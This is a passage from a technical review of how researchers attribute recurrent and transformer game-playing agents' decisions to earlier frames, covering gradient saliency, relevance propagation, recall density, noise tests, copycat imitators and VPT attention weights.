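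Most evidence on these methods comes from networks that classify sequences. In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs on artificial sequences of 100 steps with 100 features each. The sequences contained random noise, plus a block of features shifted up for one class and down for the other. The network gave its answer after the last step. They then compared the gradient map with the block's known position, using an overlap score on which 1 is a perfect match.

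They also tested an LSTM with input-cell attention. At each step, this network receives a learned weighted combination of all inputs so far, which gives the gradient a direct path to earlier inputs.

| Position of the block | LSTM accuracy | LSTM overlap | Accuracy with attention | Overlap with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0–30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| Steps 30–70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
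| Steps 70–100 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

The LSTM's two zero scores have different causes. With an early block, the network's accuracy was close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so it had not learned to use the block and the map correctly omitted it. With a block in the middle, the network was almost always correct and only the block indicated the class, so the gradient should have highlighted the block but did not. The overlap score is also lower for maps whose values are small overall, which may explain why even the late block scored only 0.019.

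An experiment with brain scans gives stronger evidence. The networks had to identify which task a person was doing from a recording that ended with a period of rest. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so that period held nothing useful for the task. But more than 70 per cent of the top tenth of features ranked by the LSTM's gradient came from the rest period. Removing those features lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2 per cent, while removing the attention network's highest-ranked features lowered that network's accuracy by 6 per cent. The LSTM relied on earlier inputs that its gradient map had largely missed.

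However, input-cell attention has limited use for explaining an existing agent. It changes the network, which must then be retrained and may solve the task differently. It also needs access to all the earlier inputs, so the recurrent state is no longer the only way they can affect a decision.

Ismail and colleagues blame the LSTM's forget gate, which controls how much old content a cell keeps. Their approximation for each step multiplies this gate by the output gate and the slope of tanh. This seems to overstate how much the gradient shrinks, because only the forget gate multiplies a cell's value as it passes directly to the next step. The output gate and tanh apply when the network reads the memory out. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, point out that an LSTM can pass training errors back to all its inputs without shrinking them if its forget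 gates are at or close to 1. How fast the gradient vanishes therefore depends on what the network has learned.

### Relevance propagation through LSTM gates

Layer-wise relevance propagation is harder to apply to an LSTM than to a feedforward network, because an LSTM multiplies signals by gates, and it isn't obvious how to divide the relevance of the product between the two. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) proposed a rule that gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*.

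A cell's value is the sum of old and new content, so its relevance is split between them in proportion to their contributions. If the old content contributes 0.9 and the new content 0.1, 90 per cent of the relevance goes back to the previous step. Functions such as tanh pass relevance on unchanged, so saturation does not reduce it. In the stored-cue example, the cue receives all the relevance, although its gradient was almost zero.

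A frame can keep its full share of relevance even as its influence fades. If a cell keeps 90 per cent of its content at each step and receives nothing new, all its relevance still goes back to the original frame after 50 steps, although only 0.5 per cent of the content remains. The frame then gets full credit for a very small output, so researchers should report the size of the output alongside each frame's share.

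In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019), Arras, Osman and colleagues tested the rule on tasks with known answers. Each network read a sequence in which two numbers were marked by their position in the input vector, and had to add them or subtract the second from the first. The researchers trained 50 LSTMs for each task, each with one memory unit, and tested them on sequences of 13 or 14 steps. The table shows the average share of the attribution that fell on the two marked steps.

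| Method | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation, all to the signal | 99.95% | 99.3% |
| Relevance propagation, half to the gate | 54.1% | 42.3% |
| Relevance propagation, in proportion to gate and signal values | 18.1% | 15.0% |
| Gradient times input | 99.7% | 98.3% |
| Replacing one step with zeros | 99.8% | 25.4% |

The last row suggests that replay tests can mislead when they remove an input. Subtraction requires the network to remember which number came first, and it had always seen two marked numbers in training. Arras and colleagues suggest that removing one of them disrupted the network. Replacing it with another number from the usual range would have kept the sequence realistic. For the same reason, a frame with the opposite cue is a better replacement than a blank one.

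A second experiment measured how far an LSTM's accuracy fell when up to three words were removed from film reviews. Scores were scaled so that random removal got 0 and removal guided by deleting words one at a time got 100. The all-to-signal rule scored 97, gradient times input 66 and the plain gradient 35. Deleting words one at a time is close to a replay test, so the rule came close to replay's ranking of the words with a fraction of the computation.

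The argument for giving gates no relevance is that they control the flow of information but don't carry any. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) also gives them none, citing earlier evidence that the method works badly when gates take part. But in a game, a frame may matter because of what it does to a gate. Suppose one frame shows a door code and a later frame signals whether to keep or forget it. If the later frame acts only through the forget gate, it receives no relevance, even though a replay test would show that replacing it erases the code.

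*RUDDER* (2018) uses relevance propagation through an LSTM to divide a predicted total reward among the steps of an episode. This helps the agent learn which steps led to a delayed reward. The LSTM predicts reward and does not choose the actions, so the result shows which steps affected the prediction, which may differ from what the policy's memory contains.

### Finding the right step and the right pixels

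An attribution may find the right frame but the wrong part of it. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, using 70 artificial datasets with 50 time steps and 50 features. They trained LSTMs, convolutional networks and transformers, then applied gradients, integrated gradients, feature replacement, Shapley sampling and several other methods. They reported results only for networks with more than 95 per cent accuracy, so failure to learn the task cannot explain a poor attribution.

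Overall, the methods identified important steps better than the important features within them. If a step mattered, they often highlighted nearly all of its features. For LSTMs, removing the features a method ranked highest did not clearly reduce accuracy more than removing features in random order. These results suggest that, for game agents, a score for a whole earlier frame is more trustworthy than a detailed map of its pixels, though the LSTM results are a reason to check the frame's score too.

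Ismail and colleagues propose a correction called temporal saliency rescaling. It blanks each time step in turn and measures how much the entire saliency map changes. For steps whose effect exceeds a threshold, it does the same for each feature and multiplies the two scores. With plain gradients in a convolutional network, this raised a combined measure of precision and recall from 0.331 to 0.399 on one dataset and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another. The method would take a lot of computation on images. With 50 frames of 7,056 pixels each, and a tenth of the frames above the threshold, it would require 35,330 saliency maps. Grouping the pixels into regions would reduce that number.

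Video networks are closer to game-playing agents because they also combine image filters with an LSTM. In *Excitation Backprop for RNNs*, Bargal, Zunino and colleagues (2017) start from the network's answer and pass probabilities back through positive connections only, first through time and then through the image filters. They normalise the result over all frames, so one backward pass shows when and where the evidence appeared. A contrastive version subtracts a second map, computed with the signs of the final weights reversed, to remove evidence shared with other answers. The method requires an LSTM that replaces tanh with another activation function, so it does not apply directly to a standard agent.

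To test whether the method could locate an action in time, they inserted one action into a video of another and used the contrastive map to find it. When the action lasted 65 of the 128 frames and its length was known, the method had an average precision of 73.5 per cent, against 47.7 per cent for the network's predicted probability at each frame. When the length was unknown, the scores were 62.0 and 35.7 per cent. For an 11-frame action of unknown length, the method scored only 4.1 per cent. On a standard set of longer videos, the map's peak fell within the action 65.1 per cent of the time, which was no better than the peak of the predicted probability (65.8 per cent). A random point scored 57.3 per cent.

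These tests compare the maps with when the action happened. But a network might recognise skiing from the snow before anyone starts to ski, and a map that correctly highlighted those earlier frames would count as an error. Replacing the highlighted frames and measuring how the network's answer changes would be a better test of reliance.

### State-space models

State-space models are a newer kind of recurrent network whose memory update is linear, which makes them easier to take apart. In simplified form,

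hₜ = aₜ × hₜ₋₁ + bₜ × xₜ

and the output is cₜ × hₜ. The contribution of an input k steps back is its value times b at that step, times every a since then, times the current c. If the memory starts at zero, the contributions add up exactly to the output. In Mamba, the best-known recent design, the inputs themselves determine a, b and c. An input can therefore erase older content by making a small, but it gets no credit for doing so if the calculation treats a as fixed. This is the gate problem again.

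A full Mamba network has many layers with further nonlinear steps, so the exact sum for one layer does not hold for the whole network. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) describes how relevance propagation must change to handle Mamba's activation function, selective memory and multiplicative gates, and notes that few studies have examined how to explain such models. *LaTIM* (2025) breaks down the contributions of individual tokens, the units of input, in two versions of Mamba, and its method can be adapted to other linear recurrent networks. For visual models, *READ* (2026) attributes the outputs of the video network VideoMamba by examining its memory updates, and *MambaLIFT* (2026) compares inputs with a reference in the image network VMamba. These methods could suit game agents with state-space memories, but they were developed for language, images and video.

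### How far back do trained agents look?

Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, applied backpropagation through time to trained agents. The observations in their tasks are short lists of numbers, not images. For a run that ends at step T, they calculate

range = Σ wₜ × (T − t) / Σ wₜ

where wₜ is the average size of the gradients of all later outputs with respect to observation t. They trained agents with PPO and four kinds of memory: a GRU, an LSTM, a state-space model called LinOSS, and LEM, a recurrent network designed for long sequences. In CartPole the agent balances a pole and needs little or no history. In the copying tasks it must report what it saw exactly k steps ago.

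| Task | GRU | LSTM | LEM | LinOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1.9 | 9.6 | 9.9 | 12.4 |
| Copy, k = 1 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 10.6 | 11.1 |
| Copy, k = 10 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 16.6 | 16.7 |

The range is longer for k = 10 than for k = 1 in every column, but it is a poor estimate of k. With k = 1, the GRU agent scored 0.98 out of 1 on the copying task, so it had clearly learned to use the previous observation, yet its range was 8.4.

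Part of the excess may come from the formula, which averages a frame's influence over all later decisions but measures the lag from the frame to the end of the run. An agent that copied the previous observation at every step of a 50-step run would have a range of 10.9. Measuring each lag from the frame to the decision it affected would give 1. The formula also leaves out the influence of the current observation, so an agent that hardly uses its memory can still have a long range.

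Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues checked their results by rebuilding the agent's memory at every step from only the last m observations. They report that scores recover once m exceeds the range, and in several tasks this is roughly true. But the LSTM agent for CartPole scored best with m = 1, despite a range of 9.6. In a version with noisy, incomplete observations, a larger LEM agent scored 0.47 with its ordinary memory and 0.95 with a memory rebuilt from about 14 observations. Older history seems to have made that agent worse, so a long range doesn't show that the agent benefits from what it remembers.

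They list causal perturbation checks, which would include replay tests, as future work. Wang and colleagues also rely on gradients through memory to draw maps of old frames for agents that play from pixels, so the maps could omit a cue that an agent has stored firmly.

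## Do trained agents rely on earlier frames that should not matter?

An old frame can influence a decision even when it holds nothing the agent needs. To detect this, a researcher has to know which frames the agent needs. Wang and colleagues built a set of ten games for this purpose, called POPGym Arcade, with a fully observable and a partially observable version of each game. They found that agents with a memory were sensitive to old frames in both versions. There is good evidence that old frames have some influence, but weaker evidence on how much. Agents that learn by imitating recorded players can have a more damaging problem. They may use earlier frames to work out what the player was just doing, and then repeat it.

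### Two versions of every game

The two versions of a game, which Wang and colleagues call twins, have the same rules, rewards, actions and image format. They differ only in what the images show.

| Game | Fully observable version | Partially observable version |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator | Treasure and TNT always visible | Treasure and TNT visible only in the first frame |
| Battleship | Every hit and miss marked | Only the mark under the cursor visible |
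| Skittles | All falling blocks visible | Each block visible half the time |
| CartPole | Cart, pole and arrows for their speeds | Only the arrows after the first frame |
| Tetris | All blocks visible | Blocks invisible once they have landed |

In the fully observable version, a perfect agent could choose its actions and predict its reward from the current frame alone, so any influence from older frames is unnecessary. In the partially observable version, we can sometimes tell which older frame should matter. In Navigator, for example, an agent that plays well has to remember the first frame until it reaches the treasure.

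This reasoning has a small gap because the images have limited resolution. CartPole's arrows are longer at higher speeds, but an arrow a few pixels long gives only a rough speed, and the last few frames could make the estimate more precise. That would not justify using frames from much earlier in the episode. The imprecision also seems to matter little in practice, because a network without memory scored 0.99 out of 1 on the easy version.

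### Recall density

To measure the influence of an old frame, Wang and colleagues calculate gradients backwards through the agent's memory. For a recording that ends at step n, the total for the frame at step t is

z(t) = Σₐ Σᵢ |∂Qₙ(a)/∂xₜᵢ|

where Qₙ(a) is the Q value of action a at the last step and xₜᵢ is pixel value i in frame t. The sum runs over five actions and, for the smaller of the two image sizes, 49,152 pixel values (128 by 128 pixels in three colours).

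The recall density of a frame is its share of the total for all frames:

δ(t) = z(t) / [z(0) + z(1) + … + z(n)]

Recordings differ in length, so Wang and colleagues rescale the time in each one to run from 0 to 1, then average the densities over several recordings.

Like other absolute totals, z is vulnerable to noise in the background, and it also includes any shift that affects all five Q values equally. For agents that learn a policy directly, Wang and colleagues instead use the gradients of the action probabilities, which such a shift does not affect.

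### Old frames in fully observable games

Wang and colleagues trained agents with seven kinds of memory: a GRU, a simplified version called the MinGRU, a state-space model called the linear recurrent unit (LRU), a transformer, a linear transformer, a gated delta network, and a test-time training model, which updates some of its own weights as it plays. An eighth network had no memory. They trained each network five times on every combination of ten games, three difficulty levels and two versions, for a total of 2,400 runs. The main training method was PQN, a simplified form of Q-learning that does not store past experience.

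Every agent with a memory also had a connection that bypassed it, carrying the current frame directly to the later layers. An agent could therefore have learned to ignore its memory when the current frame was enough.

The agents did not learn to ignore old frames. Wang and colleagues divided each recording into thirds and found that in every fully observable game, recall density was spread over the whole recording. An agent that ignored old frames would have all of it in the last third. Even in CartPole, a considerable part of the density fell on frames the agent did not need.

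A finer analysis divided the recordings into 16 parts and treated five of the memory models separately: the linear transformer, the GRU, the LRU, the MinGRU and the transformer. Wang and colleagues plot the shares without giving percentages, but they report that unneeded frames tended to affect later decisions whichever memory model the agent used. Even for the LRU, which was among the best cases, much of the density lay on old frames. They call this value smearing, because the value estimate spreads credit over irrelevant history.

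Smearing also occurs with algorithms other than PQN. It appeared with DQN, which learns from stored experience, in the three games tested. With PPO, it also appeared in the action probabilities, so old frames affected the policy as well as the agent's prediction of its reward.

### Does a memory harm an agent that doesn't need one?

The network without memory is the control. If memory were harmless, agents with it would score at least as well as this network in the fully observable games. Scores can range from −1 to 1, and the table gives averages for the hard level of Navigator and the easy level of Tetris.

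| Memory | Navigator, fully observable | Navigator, partially observable | Tetris, fully observable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | −0.07 | −0.23 |
| LRU | 0.94 | 0.40 | −0.99 |
| GRU | 0.90 | 0.38 | −0.99 |
| MinGRU | 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.99 |
| Gated delta network | −0.40 | −0.26 | −0.99 |
| Linear transformer | −0.45 | −0.41 | −0.99 |
| Test-time training | −0.47 | −0.41 | −0.99 |
| Transformer | −0.49 | −0.49 | −0.99 |

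In Navigator, the network without memory did well only when it could see the treasure, which confirms that the version with the treasure out of view requires memory. But when the treasure was in view, five of the seven memory models did much worse than this network. In Tetris, all seven did. Wang and colleagues call this effect memory bias.

Smearing may not be the cause of the low scores. In fully observable Navigator, the LRU agent matched the network without memory even though its saliency maps still highlighted old frames, so an agent can play well while being sensitive to frames it doesn't need. The weaker models may instead have been harder to train. Wang and colleagues chose settings by trial and error with the LRU, the MinGRU, the linear transformer and the network without memory, then used the same settings for all the PQN agents. They acknowledge that more tuning could improve some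 of the models.

Low scores also limit what recall density can show. The known answer describes a perfect agent, and an agent that has barely learned the game need not behave like one. In Autoencode, a card game in which the agent must play back a sequence in reverse, the network without memory scored 0.26 on the easy, fully observable version, while five human players averaged 0.79. CartPole gives clearer evidence because the LRU agents almost reached the maximum score at all three difficulty levels.

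The difference between the two versions also doesn't measure how much an agent needs its memory. In the hard level of Battleship, the LRU agent scored higher when most of the marks were hidden (0.60) than when they were all visible (0.47).

### Could the old frames be relevant after all?

Old frames could properly affect a value estimate in a fully observable game if the agent acts partly on what it remembers, because its future reward depends on its actions. For example, an agent might go left at a fork whenever it saw a red light earlier, even though the left path is longer. The light is irrelevant to the best policy, but an accurate prediction of this agent's future reward has to take it into account.

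Wang and colleagues ran an experiment that helps to rule this out as the whole explanation. They set the discount factor to zero, so that Q values predicted only the next reward. In a fully observable game, that reward depends only on the current situation and the chosen action, not on what the agent does later. The saliency maps for an LRU agent in CartPole still showed smearing.

CartPole is not ideal for this experiment because, in its usual form, the agent earns the same reward for every step it keeps the pole up. The next reward is therefore almost constant, and a good prediction hardly depends on any frame. All the gradients may be very small, and a map scaled to its own brightest pixels could look smeared even though nothing on the screen mattered much. The experiment would be more informative in Battleship, where the next reward depends on whether the agent fires and on what it has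 already hit.

Old frames might also repeat information in the current one. In CartPole, an agent can read the cart's speed from an arrow or infer it from the cart's position over several frames. Both give nearly the same answer, and nothing in training penalises the agent for mixing them. The project's website, *Investigating Memory in RL with POPGym Arcade*, describes smearing as a sign that agents are "memorizing noise rather than extracting state". The gradients do not establish this, because they show that an old frame has an effect but not whether the agent took accurate information or noise from it. An agent that scores 0.99 has also evidently extracted most of what it needs.

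### How can many small influences add up to 75 per cent?

Recall density adds up the influence of all the older frames, and a recording may have hundreds of them. Suppose an agent has seen 300 frames, and that z is 10 for the newest frame and 0.1 for each of the other 299. Together, the older frames account for 29.9 out of 39.9, or 75 per cent of the recall density, even though each has only 1 per cent of the newest frame's influence.

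If this recording were divided into thirds, the first would have 25 per cent of its density, the second 25 per cent and the last 50 per cent. That is clear smearing by Wang and colleagues' standard, even though an agent like this is 100 times as sensitive to the newest frame as to any other.

The share also depends on the length of the recording. With the same values of z, it changes as follows:

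| Frames in the recording | Share of the older frames | Influence of one older frame relative to the newest |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16% | 1% |
| 300 | 75% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 97% | 1% |

Episodes of Breakout in POPGym Arcade can last thousands of steps. A higher share for older frames in Breakout than in a short game could therefore be due only to episode length.

Rescaling time causes a similar difficulty, because the same short memory looks much longer in a shorter recording. If an agent uses only the last ten frames, all its recall density falls in the last 3 per cent of a 300-frame recording but in the last half of a 20-frame recording.

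The 75 per cent still has some meaning, because many weak influences can add up. If changing all 299 older frames pushed the output in the same direction, the combined effect would be 29.9, three times that of changing the newest frame. A background colour that stayed different for the whole game might do this. If the pushes were random and unrelated, they would mostly cancel, and their typical combined size would be 0.1 × √299, or about 1.7. That is 17 per cent of the newest frame's effect, even though recall density is the same in both cases.

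Two more numbers would make recall density easier to interpret. The first is each old frame's z divided by the newest frame's z, which does not grow with the length of the recording. The second is the total z before it is divided into shares, because the shares add up to 100 per cent even when the output barely depends on any frame.

A direct test would be to clear the agent's memory before every decision in a fully observable game and measure the score. An agent with smeared gradients might score just as well without its history, like the LSTM agent for CartPole that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested.

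### Adding noise to one old frame

Wang and colleagues recorded an LRU agent playing CartPole, then replayed the recording to the agent with random noise added to one frame and the others unchanged. They compared the agent's later Q values and preferred actions with the originals.

A single noisy frame changed the agent's preferred action many steps later. In the first version of the paper, it changed the action after 50 steps, but in the 100-step example it changed only the Q values. In the later version, it changed the action after both 50 and 100 steps. Similar tests gave similar results for PPO agents with an LRU or a GRU and for a DQN agent with a linear transformer. Wang and colleagues call this effect contamination of the recurrent state.

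The noise test fills several gaps in the gradient evidence. It measures the effect of a large change, whereas a gradient describes only very small ones. It tests a single frame, so a large effect cannot be the sum of hundreds of weak influences. It can also show whether the agent would choose a different action. In the later version of the paper, Wang and colleagues plot how the Q values change relative to one another, which removes any shift common to all the actions.

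But the noise had a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range of pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. Unless Wang and colleagues clipped the result, more than 60 per cent of the altered values would have fallen outside that range. An agent may respond strongly to such an image even if it ignores the content of ordinary earlier frames.

Suppose a memory unit counts the sharp edges in a small part of the screen, e, and stores

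m = 0.01 × max(0, e − 10)

In ordinary play e is never above 8, so m is always zero.

| Change to the old frame | Edges | Change in the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Very small change | about 8 | 0 |
| Another ordinary frame | 0 to 8 | 0 |
| Random noise | 500 | 4.9 |

This unit makes the agent vulnerable to noise, but no ordinary frame affects it. Its gradient is also zero, so it could not explain the smearing. The gradients indicate that real old frames have some influence, possibly very weak, while the noise test shows that an abnormal frame can have a strong one. Neither shows that swapping one ordinary old frame for another would have changed the agent's action. Replacing an old frame with one from a different recording would test this.

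Shuffling the early frames disrupts the input less than adding noise, since every image remains realistic and only the order is wrong. A change in the agent's action would show that the action depends on the order of those frames. If the action stayed the same, the agent might still rely on the frames themselves. For example, an agent that averaged all the frames it had seen would give the same output for any order, even though every frame contributed.

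The effects found in the LRU may also differ in strength in other types of memory. Within one layer, an LRU updates its memory by a linear rule, so an input ten times as large leaves a trace ten times as large. A GRU's memory values are bounded, which limits how much one bad frame can add. Wang and colleagues also found contamination in a GRU agent, but that does not show that it was equally severe.

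Because the recording is fixed, these tests also don't show how contamination would affect the score in a real game. An agent that pushes the cart the wrong way once may correct the error at the next step, when it sees the pole start to tip. Continuing the game from the noisy frame and comparing the scores would show whether the agent recovers.

Wang and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept, not a rigorous analysis, and note that the results could differ in more complex games. They suggest that the findings could matter wherever an agent sees unfamiliar images after training, for example when a robot trained in simulation moves to the real world.

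They suggest that agents with a frame stack or a limited context window might be harder to contaminate, because a bad frame eventually drops out of the input. Another possibility is to train recurrent agents towards simpler policies that use fewer frames, but an ordinary penalty on large weights could have the opposite effect. In a MinGRU, pushing the forget gate's weights towards zero moves the gate towards 0.5, so the memory keeps about half its content at each step. Any unit that had learned to forget faster than that would then keep old frames for longer.

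### Imitators that repeat the last action

In imitation learning, the agent learns from recordings instead of reward, usually by predicting what the recorded player (the expert) did at each moment. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a common failure called causal confusion, in which the agent comes to depend on features that tend to accompany the expert's actions but do not cause them. The agent then predicts the recorded actions well but plays badly.

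The expert's previous action is one such feature. Players tend to hold a key for a while, so the last action is an excellent guess at the next one. Suppose an expert changes action at one step in ten, and compare two imitators:

| Imitator | Correct when the expert repeats | Correct when the expert changes | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always repeats the last action | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Watches the ball | 90% | 80% | 89% |

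Training that rewards correct predictions slightly favours the imitator that always repeats its previous action. In a real game, that imitator would keep doing whatever it did first, while the other would make occasional mistakes but return the ball.

An imitator can learn to copy the player's previous action even when that action is not one of its inputs, because earlier frames can reveal it. In Pong, if the paddle has moved up between two frames, the player was pressing "up". Giving an imitator earlier frames so that it can work out the ball's speed can therefore make it worse, because the same frames also let it copy the previous action. An agent that sees only the current frame would have a harder time doing this.

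Copying a player's previous action predicts the next one more accurately when the time between steps is shorter. The Minecraft agent VPT, which first learned by imitation, acts 20 times a second. A player who holds a key for half a second repeats the same action for ten steps, so an agent that copied the previous action would be right about nine times out of ten. If the agent acted twice a second, the same key press would last only one step, and copying would not help. This is a reason to test such agents for copying, but it is not evidence that VPT does it.

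De Haan and colleagues identified the problem, which they also call causal misidentification, in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). They saw signs of it in natural imitation tasks, but tested their remedy in simpler, artificial ones. Wen, Lin and colleagues describe the remedy's three steps in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). First, a network divides the observation into features. De Haan and colleagues then train a policy that can work with any selection of those features. Finally, they let the policy play to find out which selection works, and with only 20 features there are more than a million possible selections.

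Wen and colleagues focus on the previous action and call agents that repeat it copycats. Because they know in advance which feature is misleading, they do not have to search through every selection of features. Their method also trains the agent only on recordings, without letting it play. Their experiments use partially observable tasks in which the agent receives a history of observations, so it cannot just ignore the past to avoid copying. It has to keep the information past frames contain about the game while discarding the information about the expert's last move.

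*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park et al., 2021) applies an object-level correction during training on Atari games. Working with objects makes sense in Pong, where the ball's movement is useful but the paddle's movement reveals the previous action. Attribution to whole frames could not distinguish a good imitator that tracks the ball from a copycat that repeats the previous action, because both rely on the older frames.

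Pfrommer and colleagues instead start the system from different initial states and use the results to decide which features to hide from the imitator. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a feature that influences the expert, though it may leave some misleading ones visible. They tested it on CartPole and on Reacher, a simulated arm, but not on game images, where finding the relevant features is much harder.

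A replay test can detect whether a trained agent copies the previous action. A tester could edit the older frames in a recording of Pong so that the paddle appears to have been moving down instead of up, leaving the ball and the newest frame unchanged. A copycat should switch to "down", whereas an agent that follows the ball should still move to meet it. If the agent has a recurrent memory or receives its previous action directly, the tester has to change those inputs to match the edited frames. The test should also include moments when the expert was about to change direction, because at other times a copycat and a good imitator usually choose the same action.

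## What do a transformer agent's attention weights say about past frames?

At every step, a transformer agent calculates a weight for each frame in its context window. These weights are easy to plot, but they only describe how one part of the network mixes its stored frames, not each frame's share of the decision. The most detailed study of such weights in a game-playing agent examined VPT, which plays Minecraft. It found high weights on the last few frames and on certain older ones, but the evidence that those older frames affect the agent's actions is much weaker.

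### From a weight to a contribution

Units called heads carry out the attention in a transformer. For the current frame, a head calculates a list of numbers called a query. For every frame in the window, it calculates two more lists, a key and a value. The match between the query and the key of the frame at lag j gives a score sⱼ, and softmax turns the scores into weights:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(s)

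output of the head = Σ aⱼ × vⱼ

Here vⱼ is frame j's value list, and both sums run over all frames in the window. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Researchers say a head "attends to" a frame if it gives that frame a large weight.

A frame's key helps set its attention weight, but its value determines what the frame adds to the output. Suppose a maze agent must turn left or right, and one head can attend to two past frames. For simplicity, let each value be a single number that feeds directly into F, the logit of "right" minus the logit of "left".

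| Past frame | Weight | Value | Contribution to F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Arrow | 0.1 | 4 | 0.40 |

The arrow contributes more than twice as much as the wall, despite having a ninth of the weight. A head has to distribute all its weight even when no frame contains anything useful, so a large weight on a frame with a tiny value may just mean that the head is adding almost nothing.

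These contributions are calculated with the weights held fixed, but the weights depend on one another. Blocking the wall frame raises the arrow's weight to 1 and F from 0.58 to 4. Although the wall's contribution was positive, its main effect was to take weight away from the arrow. LSTM gates pose a similar problem, because a frame can matter by controlling how much of another frame gets through.

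Much of the information in a transformer also bypasses attention. In VPT, as in most transformers, a residual connection carries each frame's representation past the attention layer and adds it to the layer's output. If the current frame adds 5 to F through this connection, the wall and the arrow together supply only about 10 per cent of the total, although their attention weights add up to 100 per cent.

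Heads can also cancel each other's effects. If two heads each put a weight of 0.6 on the same old frame, and one raises F by 2 while the other lowers it by 2, the frame has no net effect on F despite the high weights.

Above the first layer, it is unclear which frame an attention weight refers to, because each frame's representation also contains information from earlier frames. A second-layer head that attends to the frame from 10 steps ago may be retrieving information that the agent saw 100 steps ago.

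### Partial repairs

Value-weighted attention multiplies each weight by the length of the frame's value vector. This gives the right ranking in the maze example, but it can fail when the values have several components. Suppose the wall's value is (0.2, 3), the arrow's is (4, 0), and F uses only the first component. The contributions are still 0.18 for the wall and 0.40 for the arrow. But the value-weighted scores are 2.7 for the wall and 0.4 for the arrow, because the length includes the second component, which has no effect on F.

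Multiplying each weight by the gradient of F with respect to that weight solves this problem. In the example, the gradients are 0.2 and 4, so the products equal the contributions. In a full network, the method is accurate only for small changes and can miss a frame whose effect has saturated.

Attention rollout is a way to trace weights through several layers. Researchers usually average the heads in each layer to get one table of weights, A. They then replace it with

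½A + ½I

where I is a table in which every frame attends only to itself. This assumes that half of each representation comes through the residual connection. Multiplying the tables for all the layers gives each original frame a share of the final representation.

In a two-layer network with three input frames, for example, the current frame might put all its second-layer weight on the middle frame. In the first layer, the middle frame might put all its weight on the oldest frame, while the other two each attend only to themselves. Someone who looked only at the second layer would conclude that the oldest frame played no part. Rollout gives 25 per cent to the oldest frame, 25 per cent to the middle one and 50 per cent to the current one.

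However, the equal split with the residual connection is only an assumption. If the residual connection carried ten times as much as attention, the oldest frame's share would be below 1 per cent. Rollout also ignores the value vectors, and because its shares are never negative, it can't show when two heads cancel each other out.

*Emoception* (2026) combines gradients with attention across layers in a video transformer that predicts changes in a player's arousal from gameplay footage. The model is not an agent, but it illustrates another difficulty with attribution to frames. Each input unit covers a patch of the screen over several consecutive frames. The method assigns the same map to every frame in that group, so it cannot distinguish between them.

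### Key frames in a Minecraft agent

*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos et al., 2024) studied a version of VPT with about 250 million parameters, trained with reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe. The model has four attention layers of 16 heads each and a window of 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. It has to chop wood, craft a series of tools, and find and smelt iron before it can mine diamonds. It succeeds in about 2 per cent of episodes, and a successful attempt takes 3 to 10 minutes. The researchers wanted to know how the agent tracks its progress with such a short memory.

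Jucys and colleagues inferred that the agent probably uses its memory of past frames, because it still coped when items were in unusual slots, including slots that are visible only when the inventory is open. When the items are on the screen, a single frame might be enough to choose the next task, since a stone pickaxe with no iron one suggests that the next job is to find iron.

One plot shows the weights over the first 1,000 frames of an episode, with time on the horizontal axis and the 128 memory positions on the vertical axis. A head that always attends to the previous frame appears as a horizontal line. A head that keeps attending to the same frame appears as a diagonal, because that frame is one step further back at each time step.

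Jucys and colleagues combined the heads by taking the largest of the 64 weights for each position and time step. The resulting plot has a dark band over the last three or four frames and diagonals for certain older frames, which they call key frames. Some key frames show a dirt or cobblestone block that the agent has just destroyed, and another shows the message that appears after it makes a stone pickaxe. Jucys and colleagues suggest that the recent frames describe the immediate past, while the key frames help the agent recognise which part of the task it has reached. They call these readings speculative and say that more evidence is needed.

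Key frames alone could not keep the agent on course for minutes, because each one leaves the window after 6.4 seconds. A 10-minute episode has 12,000 frames, or about 94 windows. The agent would have to get the information again, and it may do so from the game itself, for example by reopening its inventory or seeing that it is underground.

Several heads showed distinct patterns. Each label below gives the layer number and then the head number, both counted from zero.

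| Head | Pattern |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | Attends to the previous frame whenever the inventory is open |
| 0.9 | Attends to the previous frame, except when the inventory opens or closes, when it attends to the current one |
| 1.2 | Attends mostly to every fourth frame |
| 2.2 | Attends to the current frame when the agent looks up |
| 3.3 | Has a distinct output while the agent prepares to open the crafting table |

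The attention patterns were similar across episodes, but Jucys and colleagues examined only one trained network, a limitation they acknowledge. Retraining VPT from a different random initialization might produce heads with other roles.

### What the maximum over 64 heads hides

Taking the maximum reveals rare but strong attention, which helps when searching for key frames. But it also makes a frame look important to the whole agent even if only one head attends strongly to it.

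| Weights on a frame | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 in one head, 0 in the other 63 | 0.9 | 0.014 |
| 0.3 in all 64 heads | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The first frame looks three times as important as the second by maximum attention weight, but the second gets about 21 times as much attention on average. Neither summary accounts for the value vectors. If the one head that attended to the first frame strongly affected the action, the maximum would be the better measure.

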